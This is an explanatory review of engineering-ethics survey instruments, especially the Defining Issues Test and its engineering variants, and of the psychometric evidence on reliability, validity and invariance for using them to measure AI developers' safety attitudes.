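# Survey instruments for engineering students' professional ethics, and whether they can measure AI developers' safety attitudes

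## What these instruments measure and how they are validated

Engineering ethics instruments are tests and questionnaires that score a student's moral reasoning or sense of professional responsibility. Educators developed them to find out whether ethics teaching has any effect, and tested them mainly on undergraduates. AI safety researchers want to know how AI developers, meaning the people who design, train, test or build products on AI models, regard the harms those models could cause. Reusing one of these questionnaires takes less work than writing a new one.

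Suppose two hundred employees of an AI company fill in a questionnaire that has a good record among engineering students. They average 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 for a class of students. The employees may feel more responsible for safety than the students do. They may also have read the items differently, or suspected that their managers would see the answers, or the difference may be noise. Psychometrics, the discipline of building and checking such measures, has tools for telling these explanations apart, though some work better than others.

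### Eight instruments for engineers

Accreditation created much of the demand for these instruments. Around 2000, ABET, the body that accredits engineering degrees in the United States, began requiring programs to show what their graduates had learned, including whether they understood their professional and ethical responsibility. Departments now needed evidence about their students, not just an ethics lecture in the syllabus. Some used the Defining Issues Test, a general test of moral reasoning with no engineering content.

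Kim and Bairaktarova (2023), in *Assessment Instruments for Engineering Ethics Education*, looked for alternatives written for engineers. They searched three journals and the proceedings of the American Society for Engineering Education, mostly from 2000 onwards, for papers that both introduced an instrument and offered some evidence for it. Eleven papers passed the screening, and together they described eight instruments.

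| Instrument | Year | What respondents do | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and Science Issues Test | 2010 | Answer questions about dilemmas in science and engineering | Moral reasoning |
| Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument | 2014 | Choose an action in a design scenario, then rate the reasons | Moral reasoning |
| Pinkus and colleagues' case analysis | 2015 | Analyze a bioengineering case, which evaluators then score | Moral reasoning |
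| Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment | 2016 | Rate agreement with 50 statements | Attitudes to social responsibility |
| Four Domain Development Diagram survey | 2019 | Rate agreement with 33 statements | Experience of an ethics course |
| Civic-Minded Graduate Scale, tested on science and engineering students | 2021 | Rate agreement with statements | Civic engagement |
| Valuing Diversity and Enacting Inclusion in Engineering | 2021 | Rate agreement with statements | Attitudes to diversity, intentions to include others |
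| Engineering Social Justice Scale | 2022 | Rate agreement with statements | Orientation to social justice |

The three oldest instruments measure reasoning, while every instrument since 2016 is an agree-or-disagree questionnaire. The subject has also moved from the individual's decision to the profession's duties to society. Kim and Bairaktarova link these changes to a wider change in what engineering ethics courses teach. They also point out that none of the eight instruments covers professionalism and codes of ethics, a gap that matters for anyone interested in professional safety norms, although these are among the most common topics in the classroom.

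### Three ways of asking

In a reasoning test, the respondent reads a dilemma and ranks the considerations it raises. For example, an engineer finds an intermittent fault in a product that ships on Friday, and the respondent ranks questions such as "Does company policy require a report?" and "What risk would users accept if they knew about it?" The score depends on which questions the respondent ranks highest, and hardly at all on whether they would hold the shipment. These tests give credit for postconventional reasoning, which means judging by ideals that others can share and scrutinize instead of by self-interest or existing rules.

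An attitude scale is simpler. On the diversity scale in the table, one set of statements begins "Engineers should value diversity in order to…", and respondents rate each ending from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The score is the sum or average of the ratings. All five questionnaires in the table use this agree-disagree format. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) advises scale developers to avoid the format where they can. One reason for caution is that some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content.

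Another type of question asks for a probability, such as "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that an AI system will cause an accident that kills more than 100 people before 2035?" Unlike a rating of 6 out of 7, which no later event could show to be wrong, the answer is a belief about the world. A large enough collection of such answers can be compared with what happens to measure their calibration.

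"Safety attitude" covers how likely a person thinks a harm is, how much it matters to them, who they think has a duty to prevent it, and what they intend to do. These can vary independently. One developer may put the chance of a disaster at 1% and feel personally bound to prevent it, while a colleague puts it at 30% and thinks prevention is the government's job. Items that respondents rate by agreement can measure the last three, but none of the eight instruments, as Kim and Bairaktarova describe them, includes a question about probability.

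### Reliability

Classical test theory assumes that an observed score is a true score plus random error, such as the small change in a total when a respondent misreads an item or loses concentration. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences between people. It is therefore a property of a particular group's scores. If everyone in a company holds much the same view, there is little real variation to detect, and reliability falls even though the questionnaire has not changed.

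Most studies estimate reliability from a single sitting with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is the average covariance between pairs of items, multiplied by the square of the number of items and divided by the variance of the total score. It is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Alpha assumes that every item tracks the construct equally strongly, and where this fails, it usually underestimates reliability. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, simulated four items and 100 respondents with a true reliability of .70, and alpha averaged about .61.

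McDonald's omega drops the assumption of equal strength. It uses each item's loading, λ, which expresses how strongly the item reflects the construct, and its error variance, σ²:

$$\omega = \frac{(\sum \lambda_j)^2}{(\sum \lambda_j)^2 + \sum \sigma_j^2}$$

Ten items that each have a loading of .6 and an error variance of .64 give a reliability of 36 / (36 + 6.4), or .85. Five such items give .74. Adding items raises reliability even when the new items are no better than the old ones, so a high figure for a 50-item questionnaire may partly reflect its length.

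How reliable a scale needs to be depends on its use. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) reports that physics education researchers ask for a reliability of at least .7 to measure groups and at least .8 to interpret an individual's score. The threshold for groups is lower because random error largely averages out over a few hundred people. Baker gives the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen people in the right order as 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, where R is the reliability. A test with zero reliability gets the order right half the time. The chance rises to 82% at a reliability of .70, 85% at .80, and 90% at .90. Baker concludes that a test needs a reliability of about .9 to catch at least 80% of the people who truly belong in the top few percent. A scale with a reliability of .70 would therefore be poorly suited to identifying a company's least safety-minded employees,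 even if it were adequate for comparing two departments.

The standard error of measurement expresses an instrument's reliability in score points. It is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of .84, the standard error is 4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points on either side of a person's score.

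A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one thing, though researchers often treat it as proof. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, a critique of the coefficient, explains that alpha depends on the average covariance between items, while how those covariances are distributed is the evidence for how many things the items measure. For example, a questionnaire with two clusters of five items, with correlations of .6 within each cluster and zero between them, measures two unrelated things but has an alpha of .78. The course survey in the table may be a milder real case. Its alphas supported the consistency of each of its six constructs, but a direct test of the overall structure gave only weak support.

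### Validity evidence

A scale can give consistent scores without measuring what its label suggests. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other American bodies, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. On this view, each new interpretation or use of a questionnaire needs its own support. For example, evidence that a scale detects the effect of an ethics course does not show that it can rank employers.

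Jebb, Ng and Tay (2021), in *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances*, describe theorists who disagree and treat validity as a property of the test. On their view, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Jebb and colleagues see no sign of the dispute ending. It matters little in practice for the AI company, since both sides would want to know what produced these respondents' scores.

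Content evidence, one of four common kinds of validity evidence, concerns whether the items cover the construct and leave out anything unrelated to it. Survey developers usually gather it from expert panels and from interviews in which members of the target group think aloud as they answer. Stefana and colleagues suggest three to ten experts and five to fifteen members of the group. Think-aloud interviews with AI developers would be inexpensive and could quickly show whether they read "the public" in an item as users, bystanders or everyone alive.

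Evidence from internal structure shows whether the items group together as the theory predicts. Evidence from other measures consists of correlations. A scale of professional responsibility should correlate with other responsibility scales, and much less with something like reading speed. Evidence from behavior is the most persuasive and the scarcest. An example would be finding that high-scoring engineers report more faults, or stop more unsafe tests, than low scorers in the same job. Kim and Bairaktarova mention observation of respondents' teams for only one of the eight instruments, the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, and those observers were looking for stages of moral development, not safer work.

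Software engineering researchers have a mixed record with borrowed instruments. Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, cite a review in which 48% of personality studies in the field had used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire with little or no evidence of reliability or validity. They also warn that researchers who adopt a sound psychological test often modify its items, so the evidence for the original no longer supports the version they use. A scale that replaces "engineer" with "AI developer" throughout would likewise need new evidence of reliability and validity.

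### Factor analysis and fit

Researchers usually check an instrument's internal structure with factor analysis, which uses the correlations between all pairs of items to look for a small number of underlying factors that could account for them. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher derives the groupings of items from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, then measures how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations.

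The Engineering Social Justice Scale is a reworded version of an existing scale with four parts (attitudes, perceived control over behavior, social norms and intentions). Its developers gave it to first-year and transfer students. Exploratory analysis produced three factors instead of four because the attitude and intention items merged. A similar survey of AI developers might therefore fail to separate what they value from what they plan to do, though this study was preliminary and the rewording may have contributed to the merging.

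Researchers report fit indices for confirmatory models. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated; values near 1 are good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how poorly the model reproduces the observed pattern, adjusted for the model's complexity; values near 0 are good. *The Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ) in the general population* (Terluin, Smits and colleagues, 2016) uses the customary thresholds of a CFI above .95 and an RMSEA below .06.

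The CFI and RMSEA can disagree, as Terluin and colleagues' own data show. When they fitted a single factor to 16 items about distress, the CFI of .987 indicated good fit, but the RMSEA of .100 indicated clearly poor fit. The problem, which was not apparent from the CFI, came from three pairs of items with overlapping content, such as two about disturbed sleep. Once the model allowed for those pairs, the RMSEA fell to .051.

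The thresholds are themselves disputed. Methodologists derived them from simulations of particular models, and *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, a 2026 study of a wellness scale, cites work showing that they transfer poorly to models with different numbers of items, loading strengths or estimation methods. In *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, researchers calculated separate cutoffs for 34 published models. Depending on the method, between 14% and 18% of the models they evaluated fitted well by CFI, and between none and 14% by RMSEA. A CFI above .95 in a paper on an ethics scale is therefore some evidence for the intended structure, but weaker evidence than the usual wording implies.

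### Measurement invariance

To compare students with AI company staff, a researcher needs items that relate to the construct in the same way in both groups, a property known as measurement invariance. A good fit in each group does not establish this. Researchers test for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

Configural invariance means that the same items group into the same factors in both groups. Without it, the two groups' scores do not measure the same constructs. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which means that a given difference in sense of responsibility goes with the same difference in the answer to each item in both groups. A researcher can then compare relationships, such as whether responsibility rises equally with years of experience in both groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, so that a student and a developer with the same sense of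 responsibility would, on average, give the same answer to each item. A researcher can interpret the gap between 5.6 and 5.1 as a difference in the construct only if scalar invariance holds.

Scalar invariance might fail for an item such as "I raise safety problems with my team." If a company requires a review before each release, its staff will agree more readily than students will, even if both groups feel equally responsible. Terluin and colleagues found a similar effect with age. Compared with other adults, respondents under 25 reported some bodily symptoms at a lower level of the underlying complaint, and those over 65 reported some only at a higher level.

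The analyst fits the three models in turn and checks how much the fit worsens. Analysts commonly accept the stricter model if the CFI changes by no more than .01, as in *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)*.

A scale's factor structure may not hold when the scale is given to a new population. The Civic-Minded Graduate Scale was designed for graduates in general and had three domains (knowledge, skills and dispositions) with four elements in each. Kim and Bairaktarova report that when Hess and colleagues gave it to science and engineering students, the original model fitted badly and a new analysis produced five factors. Staff at an AI company would differ from the original population more than those students did, in age, occupation and employer as well as subject. The diversity scale kept a stable structure over repeated surveys, but that test did not show whether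 the structure would hold in another occupation.

### Social desirability bias

Ethics items are more prone than most to social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good instead of the true one. For example, few respondents will say that they don't care about public safety.

Social desirability bias is most visible when scores crowd at the top of the scale. Graziotin and colleagues give the example of an item scored from 0 to 5 with an average of 4.8 and almost no spread, which they would consider deleting because it barely distinguishes between respondents. The bias can also inflate reliability coefficients, which is harder to see and to deal with. These coefficients reflect random error, and flattering answers are not random. If some respondents consistently give flattering answers and others don't, the items will correlate more strongly, alpha will rise, and the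 scale will partly measure the tendency to give such answers.

Tests of invariance offer only limited protection against people shading their answers to look good. They can detect a few items on which one group does this more than the other. But if a company's staff shade their answers to every item, roughly in proportion to how strongly each item reflects the construct, the model will still pass and the staff will appear to have a higher average sense of responsibility. The statistics cannot distinguish this shading from a real difference, so the evidence has to come from how researchers run the survey. For example, they could randomly assign staff to an anonymous or a named version and compare the averages. A higher average on the named version would suggest that some of the half-point difference comes from concern about who will see the answers. Similar averages would be only mildly reassuring,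 since people also like to look good to themselves.

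## The Defining Issues Test

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is a multiple-choice test of moral reasoning that the American psychologist James Rest and his colleagues published in 1974. About half a million people had taken the original version, DIT-1, by 1999. That year, Rest's group published a revision, DIT-2, with five dilemmas instead of six. Han, Dawson and colleagues later produced a shorter version for computer experiments, the behavioral DIT. Two engineering instruments use the DIT's format.

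### The famine dilemma

*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) includes the full text of one of the five current dilemmas. Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving in a village in northern India. A rich man there is hoarding food to sell at a large profit when prices rise. Singh considers stealing from the man's warehouse a small amount of food that the man would probably never miss.

Respondents first use a seven-point scale to say whether they favor taking the food. They then rate how important each of 12 questions is to the decision, from "great" to "no" importance. Finally, they rank the four most important questions.

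The table paraphrases the 12 questions and groups them following *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, in which Choi, Han and colleagues label the questions of the older dilemma on which this one is modeled.

| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Personal interest | Is Singh brave enough to risk getting caught? Isn't it natural for a loving father to steal for his family? Is he stealing for himself or for them? Does the rich man's greed mean he deserves it? |
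| Maintaining norms | Should people uphold the community's laws? Does the rich man have a legal right to store food while others starve? |
| Postconventional | What values will social cooperation rest on? Would stealing do more good overall? Do the laws stand in the way of a basic claim that every member of society has? |
| None of the three | Does Singh know a good recipe for bark soup? Does private property exist so that the rich can exploit the poor? A third question is grammatical nonsense. |

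The decision about the food does not affect either of the test's main scores, so two people can disagree about whether Singh should steal and still get the same result. The questions are deliberately brief. Rest's group believes that a question such as "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" appeals to people who already think in those terms and can fill in the rest of the argument, while others find it vague and pass over it.

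### From Kohlberg's stages to three schemas

The theory behind the test comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about dilemmas and sorted their explanations into six stages. The lowest stages concern punishment and personal advantage, the middle ones approval and social order, and the highest ones principles of justice. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Kohlberg joked that getting the same information from a multiple-choice test would be like turning lead into gold, but scoring the interviews took trained people a great deal of time.

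Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, defend the multiple-choice format by arguing that people often cannot explain how they reach a judgment. Even experts often cannot describe how they solve problems in their own field. Kohlberg's interviews seldom detected postconventional reasoning in any country, and Rest's group thinks this is partly because people received no credit for ideas they could recognize but not put into words. However, a high score on a multiple-choice test shows only that someone finds a principled consideration persuasive when the test supplies it, whereas at work they may have to think of it without help.

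Rest's group also replaced the six stages with three schemas, general patterns of thought that people use to make sense of a situation. The personal interest schema covers how an action affects the person who takes it and those they care about. It combines Kohlberg's second and third stages, because DIT respondents treat questions from the two stages much alike. The maintaining norms schema corresponds to his fourth stage. People who use it think that laws, roles and authorities hold a society of strangers together, and that everyone has a duty to respect them.

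The postconventional schema covers the fifth and sixth stages. A person who uses it sees laws and customs as means to moral ends and appeals to an ideal of how people should live together. They must be able to justify the ideal to the people it affects and accept criticism of it. They also ask whether the rules themselves favor some people over others, since rules can do so even when they are applied equally to everyone.

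Kohlberg thought that people move up through stages of moral development, one at a time. Rest's group thinks that everyone uses a mixture of schemas and gradually shifts toward the postconventional one. The test therefore estimates how much a person relies on each schema instead of assigning them to a stage.

This theory deals mainly with the fairness of laws and institutions, which Rest's group calls macromorality. It deals less with micromorality, meaning everyday loyalty, courtesy and care. The test therefore barely measures the virtue of a developer who patiently finishes a tedious safety check because colleagues depend on it.

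### The P score

The older of the two main scores uses only the rankings. A postconventional question adds 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other questions add nothing.

Suppose a respondent to the famine dilemma ranks the question about laws and basic claims first, upholding the community's laws second, the overall good third and the loving father fourth. The first and third choices are postconventional, so the dilemma contributes 4 + 2 = 6 points out of a possible 10. If the other four dilemmas contribute 5, 4, 4 and 3 points, the total is 22 out of 50:

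$$P = 100 \times \frac{22}{50} = 44$$

The practical range of P scores is narrower than 0 to 100. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020) lists three postconventional questions in four of the dilemmas and two in the fifth, so a respondent who ranks them as high as possible earns only 43 points, for a P score of 86. Someone who ranks questions at random will score about 23 on average, so a score in the low twenties may reflect either little use of postconventional reasoning or little attention to the test.

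### Why N2 replaced P

The P score leaves out much of the information respondents provide, including all their ratings. It also doesn't distinguish someone who fills the remaining ranks with appeals to the law from someone who fills them with appeals to self-interest. Rest's group spent about 20 years looking for a better score. In one attempt, a researcher used more than 58,000 completed tests to derive statistical weights for the questions, and every resulting score did much worse than P.

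The successful idea came from a study of ethics teaching for dental students. After the course, the students gave postconventional questions more priority, as expected, but they had also become more dismissive of personal interest questions. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, built a score, N2, that counts both changes:

$$N2 = P + 3 \times \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{post}} - \bar{r}_{\text{personal}}}{s}$$

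Here $\bar{r}_{\text{post}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{personal}}$ are the respondent's average ratings of the postconventional and personal interest questions, with higher numbers meaning greater importance. The divisor $s$ is the standard deviation of the respondent's ratings across both sets of questions. The formula does not use ratings of maintaining norms questions. The developers multiply by three because the second part varies only about a third as much as the first. They then rescale the result to give N2 the same mean and standard deviation as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

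Two people might both have a P score of 44, an average rating of 4 for postconventional questions and a standard deviation of 1.25. If the first rates personal interest questions 2 on average and the second rates them 3.5, their standardized gaps are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first gets a higher N2 score.

When Rest's group rescored earlier studies, N2 usually gave clearer results than P. It was more sensitive to ethics teaching in all four studies that the group compared, separated educational levels better and showed stronger growth over time. The two scores predicted social behavior and comprehension of moral arguments about equally well, while P was slightly better at predicting attitudes to law and order. Alpha was .78 for P and .83 for N2 in one large sample, and .76 and .80 in another. The two scores were still highly correlated, at .94 and .95 in those samples.

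These gains are weaker evidence for N2 than they appear. Rest's group tried dozens of scores and kept the one that performed best on the group's own criteria. Several of those criteria, such as growth with education, assume that the theory of development is right. A score chosen because it rises steeply with education cannot independently prove that education improves moral reasoning.

### Screening out unreliable answers

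Some respondents answer carelessly, and Rest's group has received answer sheets filled in to form Christmas trees. DIT-2 therefore comes with four checks, any of which can disqualify a respondent:

- **Inconsistency.** Someone who ranks a question first should not rate others as more important. Each such conflict counts for more when it involves a higher rank, and a total above 200, out of a possible 600, is too many.
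- **Missing answers.** The respondent leaves too many ratings or rankings blank.
- **Meaningless questions.** A few questions sound impressive but mean nothing, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Respondents fail if these questions earn more than 10 ranking points.
- **Uniform ratings.** The respondent gives 11 of the 12 questions the same rating in two or more dilemmas.

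These checks are more lenient than the original ones. In a sample of 200 people, the original checks excluded 46 and the new ones 8. The original checks also removed 58% of the ninth graders but only 8% of the graduate and professional students, which cut out many of the lowest scores. Rest and colleagues think the new checks gave stronger correlations because they kept a wider range of people. The developers set the new cutoffs by trial and error, looking for ones that caught fake answer sheets without weakening the expected trends.

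The choice of screening rules can matter a great deal. When Choi and colleagues gave 353 college students the three-dilemma form of DIT-1, 103 failed its screening.

### Evidence for the scores

Rest's group judges the test by seven criteria, which its 1999 summary of more than 400 published articles sets out.

| Criterion | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Differences between educational groups | Education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance in scores |
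| Growth over time | Effect size of .80 between the first and last years of college, from about a dozen studies of 755 students |
| Understanding of moral arguments | Correlations in the .60s |
| Response to ethics teaching | Effect size of .41 for courses that discuss dilemmas, against .09 for comparison groups |
| Behavior | 32 of 47 measures show a statistically significant link |
| Political attitudes | Correlations typically between .40 and .60 |
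| Reliability | Alpha in the upper .70s to low .80s, with similar figures for retests |

Effect sizes here are differences measured in standard deviations, so the college figure is large and the teaching figure moderate. Ethics courses, or even college, may not have caused the change during college, since students also grow older and some drop out. The comparison between .41 and .09 is better evidence that teaching can raise scores.

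The education figure comes from samples ranging from junior high school to doctoral level. Scores differ less in a more uniform group, which tends to weaken correlations. The correlation between P scores and understanding of moral arguments was .67 in a sample that ranged from junior high school to graduate school, but .34 among people aged 25 to 28. A team of engineers who all have university degrees would probably produce a correlation closer to .34.

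Scores generally rise with education, but not consistently, according to the DIT-2 norms published in *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024). The title of a study of medical students, *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, describes a decline. The test's research center updated the DIT-2 norms in 2023, after 14 years. In the updated norms, women score higher than men on the postconventional schema and on N2 at every educational level and in every age group, while men score higher on the other two schemas.

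In the 1999 study of DIT-2, N2 scores averaged 20.5 among ninth graders, 30.6 among new college students, 40.4 among college seniors and 53.3 among graduate and professional students. The last group was not typical of graduate and professional students, since it consisted of 37 dental students, 13 seminarians and 3 doctoral students of moral philosophy.

The test can compare sizable groups, but it is a poor basis for decisions about individuals, and comparing one person's score with those averages can be misleading. The standard deviation was about 17 points and alpha was .81, which gives a standard error of measurement of about 7.5 points. A 95% interval around a score of 40 runs from about 25 to 55, which includes the averages of both the new college students and the graduate students.

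Evidence for the three schemas is mixed. Choi and colleagues (2020) analyzed ratings from 39,409 American undergraduates. They compared a model with three factors, one for each schema, with a model that added a general factor shared by all the questions. The first model scored .85 on one fit index and the second scored .91, where the usual minimum is .90. Choi and colleagues considered both models acceptable and interpreted the general factor as overall moral development.

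Part of this result may be an artifact. Adding a general factor gives a model more freedom, which usually improves its fit, and the factor could also reflect a habit of rating everything as important. The study's total score appears to be a simple sum in which high ratings of selfish and principled questions both raise the total. Its alpha is .84, even though the theory predicts that people's ratings of the two kinds of question should differ. The problem affects P less, because ranking forces respondents to choose some questions over others, but the study did not analyze the rankings.

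### The political objection

In 1983 the psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued that the test's measure of moral reasoning is hardly distinct from a measure of political ideology. In their view, adults who prefer principles to conventions differ from other adults in ideology rather than in moral development. They asked students to retake the test as a radical or a conservative would, and right-wing students scored higher when answering as a radical. This suggests that those students already understood postconventional reasoning but did not favor it when answering as themselves.

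The scale's history gives the objection some support. Early in the test's development, professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest P scores, and Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. They also tended to agree on what people in the dilemmas should do. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development now counts how often a respondent's choices match theirs and treats the result as a proxy for a "humanitarian liberal perspective," according to its *About the DIT*.

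Rest's group replies that moral reasoning and politics are related but distinct, as height and weight are. A person who stops treating authority as beyond question may well become more liberal, so the theory predicts some correlation. The group tested this reply with a questionnaire about civil liberties, including free speech, abortion and the rights of people accused of crimes. Among the 192 people whose DIT-2 answers passed the checks, N2 correlated at .50 with support for those liberties, and at .51 after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and for how liberal or conservative people said they were. If N2 were only a substitute for those two measures, the correlation should have largely disappeared.

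That result is less decisive because the researchers measured political identity with one five-point question. Two self-described moderates can disagree about abortion or free speech, and N2 may reflect political differences that the question missed. The civil liberties questionnaire makes this more likely, since its designer kept the statements that best separated a civil liberties group from one that backed rights selectively. Controlling for education reduced the correlation to .28.

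In a 1999 review of more than 20 studies, Thoma and others concluded that DIT scores predict outcomes beyond what political attitudes and verbal ability explain. But the dispute continued. In the title of a 2011 paper, the accounting researcher Charles Bailey asked whether the test measures "ethical judgment ability or political position." The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that the DIT measures only politics, but a difference in scores between two politically different groups may still reflect their politics. Anyone who compares such groups should measure their political views with more than one question.

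### Do the questions work alike for different groups?

Political bias could also affect particular questions. For example, Republicans and Democrats with the same level of moral reasoning might respond differently to a question about protest. This bias is hard to check for in the standard test because a respondent who ranks one question first cannot rank another first.

The behavioral DIT avoids the problem. It uses three of the original dilemmas, with eight questions about each. Every question offers three considerations, one for each schema, and the respondent picks the most important. The P score is the percentage of the 24 choices that are postconventional. Students took six and a half minutes on average to complete it.

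Choi and colleagues checked each question for differences between men and women with the same overall score. None remained after they corrected for the number of tests, but their sample included only 81 men, so they could have missed small differences. A later study of more than 1,400 students at one university in the southern United States extended the analysis to political and religious affiliation. It found measurement invariance across all the groups it compared, and no question that favored any of them to a meaningful degree. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, a more recent paper that used the behavioral DIT, cites these results and reports an alpha of .76.

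This is useful evidence against bias in individual questions, but it does not settle Emler's objection. These checks could miss the effect of liberal views, just as they could miss flattering answers, if it made every postconventional option more appealing by a similar amount.

The results are also specific to the behavioral version. Its scores correlated at .71 with DIT-1 scores, or .87 after a correction for random error, so the two tests measure much the same thing. But their scores are not interchangeable, because the students averaged 49 on the behavioral version, while those who passed the screening for DIT-1 averaged 35 on that test.

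An earlier concern was gender bias. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's approach undervalued care for others, which she associated with women. The DIT gives no credit for appeals to personal affection, but women score higher than men in the current norms. If the test does undervalue care, this does not result in lower scores for women than for men.

### Faking and verbal ability

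It is easier to see which answer looks good on an ordinary attitude scale than on the DIT. Obeying the law and caring for one's family both sound admirable, but neither earns points toward the P score. *Beyond cognitive measures*, a paper on medical school admissions, calls DIT-2 "highly resistant to social desirability bias." The center says that the meaningless questions are meant to catch people who try to fake a high score by choosing whatever sounds lofty.

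That protection works only against people who do not understand what earns a high score. Emler's conservative students raised their scores by answering as they imagined a radical would, which did not require choosing the empty phrases. A respondent who has read about the scoring could do the same more efficiently, since only two or three questions in each dilemma earn points. Students in an anonymous study have little reason to do this, but employees who expect their manager to see the results might.

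Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued in 1995 that the DIT is "simply another way of measuring verbal ability." This is plausible because the questions are abstract. In the 1997 paper, Rest and colleagues respond by citing earlier studies that controlled for general cognitive ability. In one, P still had a correlation of .51 with understanding of moral arguments and .36 with political attitudes. Verbal ability therefore does not fully explain these correlations, though the study was small.

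### Does the scale favor one moral theory?

The DIT ranks ways of thinking from less to more advanced, which requires a view about what good moral thinking is. Kohlberg took his view from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that principles are just if people would choose them without knowing their own place in society. Critics objected that this treated one disputed theory as the highest stage of human development.

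Rest and colleagues accept much of the criticism and use a broader definition of "postconventional" that covers nearly all modern moral philosophers, including the libertarian Robert Nozick and communitarian critics of Rawls. In the famine dilemma, for example, one postconventional question appeals to the overall good, as a utilitarian would, and another to a basic claim that each person has. A respondent earns the same credit for either. The test is therefore less partisan than Kohlberg's theory, but it cannot distinguish between people with very different principles.

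The broader definition still excludes theories that moral statements only express approval or disapproval, and religious ethics that rest on God's will and allow no outside scrutiny. A believer who holds such a religious view gets a lower score because of how the developers defined the scale. Evidence that educated people prefer postconventional questions cannot justify that ranking, since universities may teach people to prefer them.

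Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), who were outside Rest's group, reached a similar conclusion in *To kill or not to kill*. They reviewed measures of moral decisions about life and death and judged only two to be psychometrically sound, the DIT and a scale of utilitarian thinking. They declined to call either a gold standard because each covers only what is important in its own theory. They argue that moral decisions also depend on emotion and intuition, and that explaining differences between people by moral maturity alone is "almost certainly an oversimplification".

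### Links to behavior

The sources differ on how many of the 47 behavior measures have a statistically significant link to DIT scores. Both 1999 papers by Rest's group give 32 (68%), while the Center for the Study of Ethical Development gives 37 (79%). The center's page closely follows the wording of the 1999 summary, so 37 is probably a copying error.

Neither count shows how strong the links are, because even a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large enough sample. The 1997 paper reports three correlations between P and what it calls prosocial behavior: .32 with community involvement, .39 with civic responsibility and .38 with a scale of occupational prestige. Occupational prestige is not behavior in the ordinary sense. The other two measures came from interviews about people's lives, and P scores account for about 10% to 15% of the variation in them.

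Rest's own theory would predict a modest link. He regarded moral judgment as one of four things that lead to moral action. A person must also notice that a situation raises a moral question, care more about doing right than about competing goals, and have the persistence to follow through. An engineer with a high N2 score may still overlook a hazard, or say nothing because a deadline is close.

Ni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found positive correlations between moral reasoning and several kinds of action, including honesty, altruism and resistance to conformity. This supports a general connection between reasoning and action, but it does not show how well DIT scores predict a particular act at work, such as reporting a fault.

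Dilemmas set in a particular profession might predict such acts better. Researchers have written tests with such dilemmas for dentistry, and scores on context-specific tests correlate at least moderately with DIT scores. Rest and colleagues rewrote the DIT's own dilemmas quickly and without loss of validity, and concluded that there was nothing "magical" about the originals. They encouraged others to write tests for accountants and teachers.

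## Two engineering versions of the Defining Issues Test

A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology used DIT-2 to compare ways of teaching engineering ethics. Students' scores did not change significantly over a semester, even among those who took a full course in the subject. Borenstein, Drake and colleagues (2008) explain in *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)* that they could not tell from this result whether the teaching or the test was at fault. They thought dilemmas such as the famine might be too general to measure what students learn from technical cases. They therefore wrote the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT), published in 2010, which keeps the format of DIT-2 but replaces its stories.

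The team also considered that ethics courses might mainly help students notice ethical problems. In TESSE, their test of that ability, respondents judge whether statements identify an ethical issue in a case. In its pilot, the overall scores of students in ethics-related courses changed no more than those of a control group.

Researchers at Purdue University reached a similar view by working with student design teams. In *Utilizing an Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument in the Curriculum* (Zoltowski, Buzzanell and Oakes, 2013), they argue that engineering ethics is a distinct field because professional codes and industry regulations affect design decisions. Their Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI) uses dilemmas adapted from real student projects. However, both teams kept DIT-2's scoring, which gives no credit for appeals to a professional code.

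### The Engineering and Science Issues Test

The ESIT has six dilemmas. In one, an engineer named Jameson owns stock in a company that supplies her employer. Management wants her division to drop either that company or a rival whose part is slightly better and slightly more expensive. Nobody at work knows she owns the stock, and Jameson is unsure whether to take part in the decision.

Respondents decide what she should do, rate 12 questions for importance and rank the top four. *Moral Development of Students Entering the Civil Engineering Bachelor* (Mazzurco, Murzi and Pikaar, 2017) gives an example of each type of question. The postconventional example is whether her decision could harm the public, the maintaining norms example is whether the law requires her to report the stock, and the personal interest example is whether disclosing it would help her career. Some dilemmas also include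 nonsensical questions, as DIT-2 does.

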